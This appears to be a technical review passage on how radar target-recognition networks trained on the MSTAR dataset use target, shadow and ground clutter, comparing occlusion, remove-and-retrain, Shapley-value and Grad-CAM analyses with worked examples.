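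Making the noise more realistic takes some care. After the usual logarithmic scaling, the grain in a radar image follows a log-Rayleigh distribution, according to *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024), a study of training on simulated radar images. This distribution has a long tail toward dark values, whereas ordinary Gaussian noise is symmetrical. Neighboring pixels also tend to resemble each other when they are smaller than the radar's resolution, so noise drawn separately for each pixel is too fine-grained.

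Belloni and colleagues suggest filling the hole with values that follow the distribution of the clutter. Copying a patch of grass from elsewhere in the chip also preserves the texture. Copying works well for hiding the vehicle or its shadow but not the clutter, because the copied patch has the same brightness and texture as the original, and the recognizer may be able to identify the vehicle type from it just as well.

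Clutter from a different chip is itself associated with a vehicle type. If a T-62 is placed on ground from a BTR-70 chip and the network classifies it as a BTR-70, the fill has supplied a false clue, and the experiment has become a background swap. Averaging the network's output over ground from many chips reduces this effect but requires many more runs.

Inpainting uses a generative model to fill the hidden part of an image with plausible content. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) reports a trial of four such models for testing a seal detector. LaMa and FLUX.1-dev often produced unrealistic or incomplete fills, a third model was inconsistent, and the team chose Stable Diffusion after looking at the results. Inpainting radar images would require a model trained on radar images, and a good one might paint a hidden vehicle back in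 if the vehicle's shadow were still visible.

### Sliding a small square across the chip

Masking a whole region gives one number for that region, while an occlusion map shows in more detail which parts of the image affect the network's output. Researchers move a small filled square across the image in steps and, at each position, record either the probability the network gives the correct class or whether its answer is right. They then plot these values at the square's positions. A large square blurs the map, while a small one may hide too little to change any answer. Shorter steps give a finer map but require running the network more times.

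Belloni and colleagues adapted this method to groups of images. They shifted and rotated the MSTAR chips so that every vehicle was centered and faced right, and trained another AlexNet on the aligned chips, which scored 98.5 percent. Then they did the following for each vehicle type:

1. Place a black square of 11 by 11 pixels at the same position in every test chip of that type.
2. Record the share of these chips that the network still classifies correctly.
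3. Write this share into the 5 by 5 pixels at the center of the square's position on the map.
4. Move the square by 5 pixels and repeat until the map is complete.

On a 128-pixel chip, this gives 24 positions in each direction, or 576 runs per chip. Dark areas on the map show where the square caused many errors.

For the T-72, the BMP-2 and several other types, the darkest area was at the vehicle's highest part, usually the turret, toward the rear of the center. For the D7 it was the cabin, and the blade at the front mattered too. When the researchers grouped the chips by the vehicle's orientation instead of type, the side facing the radar usually stood out.

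In the maps for the BRDM-2 and the BTR-70, the vehicle was brighter than its surroundings, meaning a black square did less damage on the vehicle than on the ground. This is better evidence that the network uses the background than the scores with whole regions blacked out. The square covers only 121 of 16,384 pixels, less than 1 percent of the chip, so the image stays much closer to what the network trained on. For other types, the same square did more damage on the vehicle than on the ground, a difference that would be hard to explain only by the altered images being unfamiliar to the network.

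Training also made a difference. A second network, trained without random shifts, scored 95 percent. Its maps suggested that it relied on the background for the 2S1 and the ZIL too. The dark areas on its maps were larger and less sharply centered on parts of the vehicle.

The maps for each type give little information about shadows. The aligned vehicles all face right, but the radar's direction varies, so their shadows fall on all sides and blur together when the chips are averaged.

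Belloni and colleagues also made maps for radar images of three scale models, each about 1.5 meters long. The laboratory background differed between training and testing, so it was no longer a dependable clue. As one would expect, the network relied mostly on the model vehicles: the sides of the BMP-1, the center of the T-64, and the front and rear of the T-72. However, the models are mostly plastic and differ from real vehicles in other ways.

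### When hiding a region changes nothing

The occlusion map for the ZIL showed no important places. "ZIL" may be the default answer, as before, but Belloni and colleagues suggest that the truck could also have several features that are each enough to identify it. A small square hides only one of them at a time, so the network can still use the others.

This is the problem of redundancy, and it affects whole regions too. Consider two simple recognizers:

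| | Both visible | Target hidden | Ground hidden | Both hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough | Right | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Both are needed | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

If a recognizer can identify a target from either the target itself or the ground around it, hiding only one of them has no effect. A researcher who hid only the ground would wrongly conclude that the recognizer ignores it, when the recognizer will use the ground whenever the target is unclear.

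This can easily happen with MSTAR, because either the vehicle or the ground alone is enough to identify the type in most test chips. An unchanged answer after masking therefore doesn't show that the network ignores the hidden region. Hiding the regions in every combination, as Belloni and colleagues did, solves this problem as long as the fill itself doesn't cause errors. Their overall scores look more like the second row of the table, since hiding either the target or the clutter made most answers wrong. But a network of the first kind would produce the same scores if the black pixels themselves caused the errors.

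### Retraining after removal

Masked images differ from the whole images a recognizer was trained on. One way to remove that difference is to train on masked images. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, made this into a standard test called remove-and-retrain, or ROAR. The test compares attribution methods, which rank the pixels of an image by importance. It replaces the top-ranked pixels, from 10 to 90 percent of the image, with the average color in every training and test image, then trains new networks from scratch on the altered images and measures their accuracy. The better the ranking, the further accuracy should fall.

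Their control experiment, which replaced pixels at random, shows how much accuracy a network can lose when images look unlike those it was trained on. A ResNet-50 classified 76.7 percent of ordinary photographs correctly, but only 0.5 percent when 90 percent of the pixels were replaced. A network trained on such altered images got 63.5 percent right. Retraining thus recovered about 63 of the 76 lost percentage points, so most of the drop was not due to missing information.

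But retraining tests whether some network could do without a region, not whether the original network uses it. For the regions of a radar chip, remove-and-retrain is the same as the background-only and target-only controls. The two scores from the target alone are therefore compatible. The target contains enough information for a network retrained on it to score 98.5 percent, but a network trained on whole chips scores 34 percent because it can't use that information on a black background.

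Hooker and colleagues defend retraining with an experiment on artificial data that also shows the limits of retraining. Each example has 16 numbers, of which only 4 depend on the label, and all 16 contain a shared random disturbance. The researchers fitted a linear model and removed the 12 uninformative numbers first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held up until all 12 were gone.

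They conclude that testing without retraining wrongly makes useless inputs look important. However, the original model probably did use those inputs. A simpler case shows how:

x₁ = z + n and x₂ = n

The first number is x₁ = z + n, where z determines the label and n is the disturbance, and the second is x₂ = n. On its own, x₂ contains no information about the label, but subtracting it from x₁ leaves exactly z. Replacing x₂ with zero brings the disturbance back. In the 16-number version, a retrained model can cancel the disturbance using only the 4 informative numbers, so it doesn't need the other 12, but the original model may still have used them.

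The ground in a radar chip could play the role of x₂. If the overall brightness varies from one flight pass to another, a network might measure the vehicle's echoes relative to the grass. Hiding the grass would then cause errors even if the grass gave no clue to the vehicle type. So even with a perfect fill, a fall in accuracy after hiding the clutter shows only that the network uses the clutter, not that it uses it as a shortcut.

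Retraining has its own pitfalls, including that the shape of the hole can leak information. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) found that this leak strongly affects results. The hole's compactness also matters. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) removed half of each picture in a set of bird photographs. Retrained networks scored 71 percent when the missing pixels were scattered at random and 28 percent when they formed a single rectangle, though neither choice of pixels used any knowledge of the network. Researchers should therefore compare a vehicle-sized hole over the vehicle with one of the same size and shape over the grass before concluding that hiding the vehicle has a special effect.

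### Newer ways to hide a region

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) made the effect of the fill easier to see. They tested attribution methods on a network that classifies breast scans. They removed patches of each scan in order of supposed importance and tracked the network's confidence. If a method has found the patches that matter, confidence should fall quickly, so its average over the whole process should be low. As a control, they also removed patches in random order.

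| Replacement | Random order | Order given by Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 |

Black patches had almost the same effect whether they were placed using Grad-CAM or at random. Most of the variation is in the random column because black patches reduced confidence wherever they were. The black used was far darker than anything in the scans, much like zero in a radar chip. The network was right on only 57 percent of the test scans, so the ranking of the attribution methods may not carry over to better networks, but the effect of the fill is large.

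Attention masking hides part of an image without having to fill it in. It works with vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and combine information between them in a step called attention. Blocking a patch in that step removes it from the calculation. Jain and colleagues dropped patches from a vision transformer and found that most of its answers stayed the same even with large parts of the image missing. AlexNet and ConvNeXt can't skip patches this way because their filters slide over a complete grid. SARATR-X would be a good candidate for this test because it is a transformer that was pretrained with patches hidden.

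For other networks, Jain and colleagues removed half the image patches at random during training. A ResNet-50 trained this way changed its answers much less often when parts of the image were masked. The test is still run on a new network instead of the original, but this method requires training only one, whereas remove-and-retrain requires a new one for every mask.

Sridhar and colleagues correct the network's outputs without changing the network. They fit a linear formula that turns the class scores for a masked image into scores that match the network's answer for the whole image. On medical data, this reduced the bias about as well as retraining did, and sometimes better. It would correct the invented recognizer's scores by adding back the 1.5 points that the black ground removed.

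For a test of shortcuts, though, the correction could be too flexible. With ten vehicle types, it has 110 adjustable numbers, made up of a ten-by-ten table of weights and ten offsets. If the target is hidden, fitting the weights could produce a correction that identifies the vehicle from faint traces of the ground in the ten scores, even if those traces never affected the network's own answers. The test would then be close to a background-only control. Fitting only the ten offsets would correct a general bias toward "ZIL" or "ZSU" with much less risk of this.

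For the older networks behind most MSTAR results, the choice of fill still matters with all of these methods. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) note in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* that fills now range from a plain average to images from diffusion models, and that the resulting benchmarks contradict each other. A practical response is to run the same test with more than one fill, as *MambaLIFT* (2026) does with average color and blur. On MSTAR, the obvious experiment is to repeat the seven combinations of target, shadow and clutter with real grass from many different chips instead of zeros, and to publish all the network's predictions, including the wrong ones.

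## How much of the score belongs to target, shadow and clutter?

How much a region adds to the score depends on which other regions are visible, so Belloni and colleagues' masking scores don't give a single figure for the clutter. Hiding the clutter from a whole chip lowered their network's score by 65 points, but showing the clutter alone, with everything else black, gave a score of only 23 percent.

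The Shapley value combines such figures into one. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a fair way to divide what several players in a game earn together. Here the players are the target, the shadow and the clutter, and what they divide is the network's score. To compute it, one reveals the regions one at a time, notes how much each adds to the score, and averages each region's additions over every possible order.

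### Dividing 88 points

The target, shadow and clutter can appear in six orders. The calculation also needs the score for a chip with all three hidden. Belloni and colleagues did not publish that score, so the table assumes 10 percent.

| Order of appearance | Target adds | Shadow adds | Clutter adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target, shadow, clutter | 34 − 10 = 24 | 33 − 34 = −1 | 98 − 33 = 65 |
| Target, clutter, shadow | 34 − 10 = 24 | 98 − 65 = 33 | 65 − 34 = 31 |
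| Shadow, target, clutter | 33 − 16 = 17 | 16 − 10 = 6 | 98 − 33 = 65 |
| Shadow, clutter, target | 98 − 27 = 71 | 16 − 10 = 6 | 27 − 16 = 11 |
| Clutter, target, shadow | 65 − 23 = 42 | 98 − 65 = 33 | 23 − 10 = 13 |
| Clutter, shadow, target | 98 − 27 = 71 | 27 − 23 = 4 | 23 − 10 = 13 |
| **Average** | **41.5** | **13.5** | **33.0** |

The averages add up to 88, the difference between the whole chip's 98 percent and the assumed 10. The general formula is

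φᵢ = Σ [ |A|! (n − |A| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(A ∪ {i}) − v(A) ]

where φᵢ is the Shapley value of region i and n is the number of regions. A is a set of regions that are already visible when i appears, |A| is how many it contains, and v(A) is the score with only those regions visible. The sum runs over every possible A, including the empty set. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the regions in A come before i. With three regions it is 1/3 if A is empty or contains both of the others, and 1/6 if it contains one. For the clutter:

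13/3 + 31/6 + 11/6 + 65/3 = 33.0

*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) lists the properties that make the Shapley rule attractive. The values add up to the whole difference in score, an input the model ignores gets zero, and two inputs with interchangeable roles get equal values. Only one formula satisfies these and a few similar requirements.

The assumed 10 percent accuracy on all-black chips has little effect on these values. Each region comes first in two of the six orders, so raising the assumed accuracy by three points lowers every region's value by one point and leaves the gaps between them unchanged. The true accuracy must also be close to 10 percent. A network labels every all-black chip as the same vehicle type, so its accuracy on them is that type's share of the test set. Belloni's averages fit the version of the test with 2,425 chips,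 which Peng and colleagues also used, and each type makes up between 8 and 11 percent of that version. The clutter's value would be 33.7 at 8 percent and 32.7 at 11 percent.

### What the average can hide

The overall figures combine vehicle types that behave very differently. The same calculation for two of them, assuming that the network calls an all-black chip something else, gives:

| | Target | Shadow | Clutter |
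|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 41.5 | 13.5 | 33.0 |
| BRDM-2 | 1.7 | 39.2 | 58.2 |
| D7 | 66.3 | 54.8 | −21.2 |

The BRDM-2 itself contributes almost nothing to its recognition. For the D7, the clutter's value is negative because accuracy falls sharply when clutter is added to the target alone or the shadow alone. Yet adding clutter when both target and shadow are already visible raises accuracy from 87 to 100 percent. Only this last step ends in a real radar chip. The other steps compare partly black images with each other, and they make up two-thirds of the weight in the clutter's value.

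The D7's values also depend heavily on the score for the empty image, which for a single type is either 0 or 100. The network labels 80 percent of the D7's shadow-only chips "D7". Those chips are nearly black, so it may well label an all-black chip "D7" too. If it does, the clutter's value is −54.5 and the three values add up to zero.

Conversely, the Shapley value can give credit to a feature that hurts recognition in the complete picture, because it averages the feature's contributions as more of the picture is revealed. In *Seeing Through Distractions*, Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026) study features that lower the correct class's score in the complete picture but may raise it when little else is visible. In one experiment, they added a red marker to every training picture of a dog and to some of the cats, which made the marker a clue for "dog". They found that such features contribute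 less as more of the picture appears.

Opposite kinds of recognizer can also get identical values, as with the two simple recognizers from the discussion of redundancy. Whichever of target and ground is added first contributes the whole score if either is enough, while the one added second contributes it all if both are needed. Averaged over the two orders, target and ground each get half the score in both cases. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) makes the same point about photographs, where a region with a high average contribution may still be redundant.

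An interaction measure tells these recognizers apart. For two regions it is

v(both) − v(first alone) − v(second alone) + v(neither)

which is −1 if either region is enough and +1 if both are needed. With a third region in the image, we calculate this once with the third region hidden and once with it visible, then take the average. Belloni's scores give 18 and 54 for target and clutter, so the interaction is 36. It is 16 for shadow and clutter, and 11 for target and shadow.

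All three are positive. This could mean that the network combines information from different regions, but errors caused by the black fill could produce the same pattern.

### Eight networks compared

Li and colleagues made the most thorough use of Shapley values on MSTAR. They trained eight networks and used the SARbake outlines to split each chip into target, shadow and clutter. To hide a region, they filled it with weak noise. They divided the network's raw score for the correct type, rather than its accuracy, among the three regions. This is the score before softmax, the final step that turns raw scores into probabilities. They calculated the Shapley values on training images and averaged them over five runs. The shares below are percentages.

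| Network | Parameters (millions) | Target | Shadow | Clutter | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-ConvNet | 0.3 | 44.5 | 19.6 | 35.9 | 95.7 |
| AM-CNN | 2.6 | 53.2 | 19.7 | 27.1 | 97.2 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 4.0 | 40.8 | 28.2 | 31.0 | 92.8 |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 6.5 | 38.2 | 28.6 | 33.3 | 93.1 |
| MVGGNet | 16.8 | 33.0 | 32.8 | 34.2 | 95.8 |
| ResNet34 | 21.3 | 34.5 | 26.1 | 39.4 | 95.8 |
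| ResNet50 | 23.5 | 36.5 | 25.7 | 37.8 | 98.0 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 27.8 | 27.4 | 23.0 | 49.7 | 98.2 |

ConvNeXt-Tiny has both the largest clutter share and the highest test accuracy, so anyone choosing a network by its benchmark score would pick the one that apparently relies most on the ground. Without pretraining on photographs, ConvNeXt-Tiny relied on clutter even more and got only 55 percent of the test chips right.

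The clutter share measures how much clutter contributes to the correct type's score, so a share of 50 percent does not mean that half the correct answers depend on clutter. The network picks the type with the highest raw score, so a correct answer depends on the gap between the correct type's score and the next-highest score. If the grass raised the scores of all ten types equally, the answer would stay the same, but the increase in the correct type's score would still count toward the clutter share.

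The interaction between target and clutter was the strongest of the three pairwise interactions in every network except MVGGNet, so in seven of the eight. This agrees with the calculation from Belloni's scores, even though the fill and the kind of score were different.

Li and colleagues also tracked A-ConvNet during training. The values of all three regions rose along with accuracy, but the clutter's share of the total rose early and fell later. They conclude that the network concentrated on differences in the background at first. That is plausible, since the average brightness of the grass is much simpler to learn than the shape of a turret. But the curve comes from a single run, and the other networks showed different patterns.

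### Making the ground equally bright

To find out what the networks were using in the clutter, Li and colleagues looked at the signal-to-clutter ratio (SCR), the brightness of the target relative to the surrounding ground. They define it in decibels as

SCR = 20 log₁₀(mean target brightness / mean clutter brightness)

In the training chips, the average SCR runs from 9.3 dB for the BTR-70 to 16.7 dB for the ZSU. The BTR-70 is about 2.9 times as bright as the ground around it, and the ZSU 6.9 times. The types rank in the same order in the test chips, and no type's average differs by more than 0.7 dB between the two sets. A network could therefore narrow down the type from SCR alone.

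Li and colleagues removed most of this clue by changing the brightness of the ground in the training chips:

1. Measure the chip's SCR.
2. Draw a new value, SCR′, at random between 11 and 14 dB, whatever the vehicle type.
3. Multiply every clutter pixel by α = 10^((SCR − SCR′)/20), leaving the target and shadow alone.

If a BTR-70 chip at 9.3 dB draws 12.5 dB, α is 0.69 and its grass gets darker. For a ZSU chip at 16.7 dB with the same draw, α is 1.62 and the grass gets brighter. The networks trained on the altered chips had these clutter shares and test accuracies, in percent:

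| Network | Clutter share before | Clutter share after | Test accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-ConvNet | 35.9 | 6.6 | 90.3 |
| AM-CNN | 27.1 | 11.2 | 90.5 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 31.0 | 24.2 | 77.6 |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 33.3 | 23.9 | 83.1 |
| MVGGNet | 34.2 | 22.5 | 90.8 |
| ResNet34 | 39.4 | 36.9 | 86.5 |
| ResNet50 | 37.8 | 36.3 | 93.3 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 49.7 | 45.3 | 95.2 |

Clutter's share of the score fell almost to zero for A-ConvNet but stayed mostly intact for the three largest networks. Multiplying all the clutter pixels by the same number changes their brightness but not their pattern, so Li and colleagues infer that the large networks had memorized the ground's texture.

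Texture is a good candidate, but the multiplication also preserves the position of every bush and rut, and any echoes from the vehicle that fall outside its outline. The networks differ in pretraining as well as size: MVGGNet and the three larger networks started from weights pretrained on photographs, while the four smaller ones did not. Pretraining probably isn't why the larger networks kept using clutter, since it reduced ConvNeXt-Tiny's use of clutter, but training all eight from the same kind of starting point would settle this.

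SCR depends on the vehicle as well as the ground, so a vehicle that reflects strongly has a high SCR on any field. In Li's JPEG images, the vehicles are all roughly equally bright, while the ground varies more, by a factor of 2.6 between types. Some fields may really have been darker, or the JPEG conversion may have darkened the ground around strong reflectors. If the conversion is responsible, equalizing the SCR also removed real information about the vehicle.

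Peng and colleagues tested the role of brightness more directly, without retraining. Making the clutter in the test chips 3 dB darker leaves the vehicle easier to see, but the accuracy of six networks still fell by 24 to 63 points. Making the clutter 3 dB brighter lowered accuracy by 35 to 73 points. The loss from darker clutter is the stronger evidence, because it is hard to explain unless the networks had learned how bright the ground should be for each vehicle type. In *IRASNet* (2024), a network called DANN, trained on simulated radar images, lost only about 1 point when the ground in real test images got 3 dB darker, and 27 points when it got brighter.

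### The same network with different shares

Sundararajan and Najmi warn that the uniqueness of the Shapley value means little in practice, because researchers can define the score v(A) in many ways and get very different results. The fill is part of that definition. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that drawing the fill from a different set of data changes the quantity being estimated, so taking more samples would not make the two results agree.

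Radar studies give different estimates of clutter's share of the score, even for the same network. Peng and colleagues used the same three regions as Li and colleagues, but divided the network's normalized confidence and used test images. They attribute 24 percent of A-ConvNet's score to clutter, while Li and colleagues attribute 36 percent. For MVGGNet the two studies nearly agree, at 33 and 34 percent. But a later paper from Li's team, *Hierarchical Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023), reports a clutter share of 56 percent for MVGGNet.

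In that study they used zeros as fill, a different split of MSTAR, and only two regions, which they separated with a brightness threshold. The threshold picks out bright pixels, so it groups the dark shadow with the clutter, which alone could account for much of the increase. The team calls the result a rough estimate. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Contrastive Learning Model Based Background Debiasing in SAR ATR*, also used two regions and filled with zeros. They found background shares of 35 and 36 percent in two networks that had learned their features without labels.

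Shares are easier to compare within one study, where the choices stay the same. For example, Peng's clutter shares all fell below 10 percent after training with replaced clutter. However, the three shares add up to between 97 and 99 percent for five of Peng's six original networks, but to 109 percent for MobileNetV2. That total is impossible if the score is a probability, so at least one of the MobileNetV2 figures is probably wrong.

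Li and colleagues turn the values into shares by dividing each one by the sum of the absolute values. This keeps the minus sign, but the shares don't add up to 100 percent when some values are negative. For the D7 in the worked example, the shares are 47 percent for the target, 39 for the shadow and −15 for the clutter, which total about 70 percent. Averaging over types can still hide negative values. A-ConvNet's target share was 44.5 percent overall, but the target's contribution was negative for the four types with the lowest SCR, so replacing the vehicle with noise tended to raise the correct type's score.

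*IRASNet* goes further and drops the sign altogether. It scores individual pixels with SHAP, a common tool for estimating Shapley values, and adds up the absolute values in each region. By this measure, clutter accounts for 36 percent of DANN's decisions and 6 percent of the proposed network's. But a pixel that counts against the correct answer adds as much to its region's share as one that counts in favor. Small positive and negative values also add up instead of canceling, and this noise inflates the clutter's share most because clutter covers most of the chip.

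The choice of fill can matter more than any of this. In the worked example, about 22 of the clutter's 33 points come from adding it to the target and shadow, which raises accuracy from 33 percent on a black background to 98 percent on the whole chip. If filling with real grass from other chips instead of black raised that 33 percent to 80 and left the other scores unchanged, the clutter's value would fall from 33.0 to 17.3, even though the network was the same.

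## What do saliency and Grad-CAM maps show on target images?

An attribution map shows the importance scores of pixels or patches as a heat map, usually with red for the highest. The researcher checks whether the red lies on the vehicle or on the grass. Unlike Shapley values for target, shadow and clutter, the map doesn't require anyone to outline those regions first. The most popular maps also take little compute, because they need only one forward and one backward pass through the network.

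### Saliency and integrated gradients

The score that a network gives a vehicle type depends on every pixel through a long formula that can be differentiated. Gradient saliency, which *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* traces to a 2014 paper by Simonyan and colleagues, measures how fast the score changes with each pixel:

Sᵢ = |∂f/∂xᵢ|

Here f is the score for the chosen type and xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i. Backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, computes the derivative. If Sᵢ is 0.3, a small increase in the pixel's brightness changes the score by about 0.3 times that increase. The formula discards the sign, so Sᵢ doesn't show whether the score rises or falls.

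A pixel can contribute a lot to the score and still have a saliency of zero. Suppose part of a network detects a metal corner by computing the score min(x, 1), where x is a pixel's brightness. At a brightness of 3, the score is 1, whereas it would be 0 if the pixel were black. But the score would still be 1 at a brightness of 2.9 or 3.1, so the derivative is zero and the pixel is blank on the saliency map. This could well happen in radar images, where a few reflectors are far brighter than everything else.

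Integrated gradients solve this problem by measuring the derivative along a whole path. The path starts at a baseline image x′, often all black, and ends at the real chip x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the image fades in. The integral is the average derivative during the fade, and the first factor is the pixel's total change in brightness. In the example, the derivative is 1 while the pixel brightens from 0 to 1 and 0 while it brightens from 1 to 3. The average is 1/3, and multiplying by 3 gives the right answer, 1. The values for all the pixels in the chip add up to f(x) − f(x′), just as Shapley values add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the whole image and the empty one.

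The baseline causes the same problem as the fill value in masking. If a pixel already equals the baseline, the first factor is zero, so the pixel gets no credit however much the network depends on it. With a black baseline, for example, a completely black shadow gets no credit.

### Grad-CAM

Maps of single pixels tend to look like noise. Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) gives smoother pictures because it works on a later stage of the network. A convolutional network turns the chip into a stack of feature maps, which are coarse grids that record how strongly some learned pattern appears in each place. The value in a cell of the grid is called its activation. Grad-CAM usually takes the last such stack and proceeds as follows:

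1. Run the chip through the network and keep the feature maps A₁, A₂ and so on.
2. Compute the gradient of the chosen type's score s with respect to every cell of every map.
3. Average the gradient over the N cells of each map, to get one weight per map: αₖ = (1/N) Σₚ ∂s/∂Aₖ(p).
4. Multiply each map by its weight, add the maps up, and set negative values to zero: L(p) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(p)).
5. Rescale the result to run from 0 to 1, enlarge it to the size of the chip and color it in.

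The third step can make the map point at the wrong place. Take a network with a single feature map of two cells, one over the target and one over clutter, and a score that is a weighted sum of the two activations:

| | Target cell | Clutter cell |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 4 | 2 |
| Gradient | −1 | +3 |
| Contribution to the score | −4 | +6 |
| Grad-CAM | 4 | 2 |

The score for this vehicle type is −4 + 6 = 2. Only the clutter raises it, and the target lowers it. But Grad-CAM multiplies both activations by the average gradient, (−1 + 3)/2 = 1, so the map shows 4 on the target and 2 on the clutter. A researcher would conclude from this map that the network relies on the vehicle.

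Draelos and Carin (2020) make this criticism in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*. Their method, HiResCAM, skips the averaging and multiplies each activation by its own gradient. Here that gives −4 and +6, or 0 and 6 after the negative value is set to zero. They prove that if a network ends in one fully connected layer, which takes a weighted sum of all the cells, HiResCAM computed on the last feature maps shows exactly what each cell adds to the score.

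The error cannot occur in networks that average each feature map down to one number (global average pooling) and then apply a single linear layer. Every cell of a map affects the score equally in these networks, so the gradients within each map are identical and averaging them changes nothing. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM therefore give the same picture. Draelos and Carin name ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet as networks of this kind. AlexNet and VGG, which MSTAR researchers often use, have several fully connected layers after the feature maps. In those networks, Grad-CAM can make the error shown in the example, and HiResCAM's guarantee does not hold.

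The averaging is most problematic when the object is small, and an MSTAR vehicle takes up less than 2 percent of its chip. In *SVD-Fusion CAM*, Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) point out that averaging treats a pattern as equally relevant everywhere in the image, which is questionable unless the object fills the frame.

People find the less accurate maps more convincing. Draelos and Carin showed crowd workers 250 pairs of maps, each pair made from the same photograph and network, with one map from Grad-CAM and the other from HiResCAM. For most kinds of object, the workers judged the Grad-CAM map to be bigger, rounder and more focused on the object. The network ended in one fully connected layer, so the HiResCAM maps were exact and the extra focus on the object was an artifact of Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM can also understate a network's focus on the object. In chest scans, it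 suggested that a network had identified lung abnormalities from the heart and the body wall, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

Even an exact map explains the score of only one target type, while the network picks the type that scores highest. *CASE* (2025) reports that Grad-CAM maps for photographs stay nearly the same when computed for a different class. If the "T-72" and "BMP-2" maps of a chip both highlight the turret, the turret may not be why the network chose one type over the other. Mapping the difference between the two scores would be more informative than mapping either one.

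### A cell over the target can contain the clutter

A Grad-CAM map has one value per grid cell, and the cells are large. VGG16, a common network with 16 layers, halves the image five times, so a chip of 128 by 128 pixels becomes a 4 by 4 grid. Each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, or nearly 10 by 10 meters of ground on MSTAR at a foot per pixel. A vehicle 7 meters long and 3.5 meters wide would fill about a quarter of one cell, but it stands in the center of the chip, where the four middle cells meet, so it is split among them. If all four have high values, the red patch covers a quarter of the chip, most of it grass and shadow. Enlarging the grid to 128 by 128 pixels blurs the edges of the cells, which makes the map look more detailed than it is.

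Earlier layers have finer grids but record simpler patterns. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues combine layers of different resolution and check whether the map's hottest point falls on the object. Combining layers raised the share of hits by 21 percentage points for the smallest objects and by 1 point for the largest.

Even with a finer grid, a cell's position is only loosely related to where its information comes from. Each layer of a network combines neighboring values, so the area of the image that can affect a cell grows with every layer. In VGG16's last grid, this area is 212 pixels wide, wider than the whole chip. A cell over the turret can therefore respond to grass at the edge of the image, although pixels near the middle of the area usually have more influence.

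This is a concern on MSTAR because Li and colleagues found that the signal-to-clutter ratio differs between vehicle types, and in their images most of the difference came from the brightness of the ground. A network could use this difference through a pattern detector that subtracts the brightness of the surroundings from the brightness in the middle. The detector's activation would peak over the vehicle, which is the bright object. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM would both highlight the vehicle, correctly showing where the activation peaks, even though the ground distinguishes one type from another.

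So red on the vehicle is weak evidence that the network ignores the ground. Red on distant grass is somewhat stronger evidence that the network uses the grass, at least in networks where the averaging error cannot occur. However, a cell over the grass can also respond to the vehicle.

### Opposite verdicts on MSTAR

Two teams have used Grad-CAM to test whether a network recognizes MSTAR vehicles by their surroundings, and they reached opposite conclusions. Heiligers and Huizing, whose 2018 study Shaya summarizes, found that a convolutional network with 97.6 percent accuracy relied on clutter for six of the ten vehicle types. Panati, Wagner and Brüggenwirth (2022), in *Feature Relevance Evaluation using Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP*, concluded that their network used only the target and that clutter "plays no role". They also used SHAP and LIME. LIME repeatedly hides random parts of an image and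 fits a linear model to the changes in the network's output.

Both findings could be correct for the networks tested. In Li and colleagues' comparison, clutter's share of the score ranged from 27 to 50 percent across eight networks trained on the same images. Training also matters, as Belloni's network appeared to rely on the background for more vehicle types when it was trained without random shifts.

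The crop and the preprocessing may also matter. Cropping a 128 by 128 pixel chip to its central 64 by 64 pixels leaves a quarter of the area and much less clutter. A contrast adjustment can leave a trace of the vehicle in the brightness of the ground. A proper comparison would hold all of these factors constant and run both teams' procedures on the same trained network.

Still, such maps cannot support the claim that clutter plays "no role". Grad-CAM drops negative values, so clutter that counts against a type does not appear. Rescaling makes weak values look like zero next to a strong peak, but they can add up over an area as large as the clutter. A map can also peak over the vehicle when the detector is responding to the brightness of the grass. LIME and SHAP avoid this last problem because they change the input, but their results depend on what fills the masked regions. None of Li's eight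 networks had a clutter share near zero after ordinary training, so a network that ignored clutter would be unusual.

Earlier research showed that networks can classify many MSTAR targets correctly from clutter alone and misclassify many when the clutter is hidden. Panati and colleagues contrast their result with this research, but they overstate its findings by saying it showed networks classifying targets solely by clutter.

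The finding of six types out of ten is also uncertain. Some of the heat on the ground could be spillover from coarse cells, and the averaging error can shift heat from the target to the clutter as easily as the reverse. But Heiligers and Huizing's conclusion has more support from other methods, because masking, occlusion and Shapley values all point to some use of clutter on MSTAR.

Wijeratne, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reached a third conclusion in *PAHD*, a project with the US Army Research Lab. They built a graph neural network that treats each pixel as a node linked to its eight neighbors, and it classified 99.2 percent of MSTAR vehicles correctly. Their maps of the most heavily weighted pixels showed the vehicle and its shadow when the classification was right, and scattered background points when it was wrong. They recommend that commanders who use the system consider that the background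 may have influenced the result in such cases.

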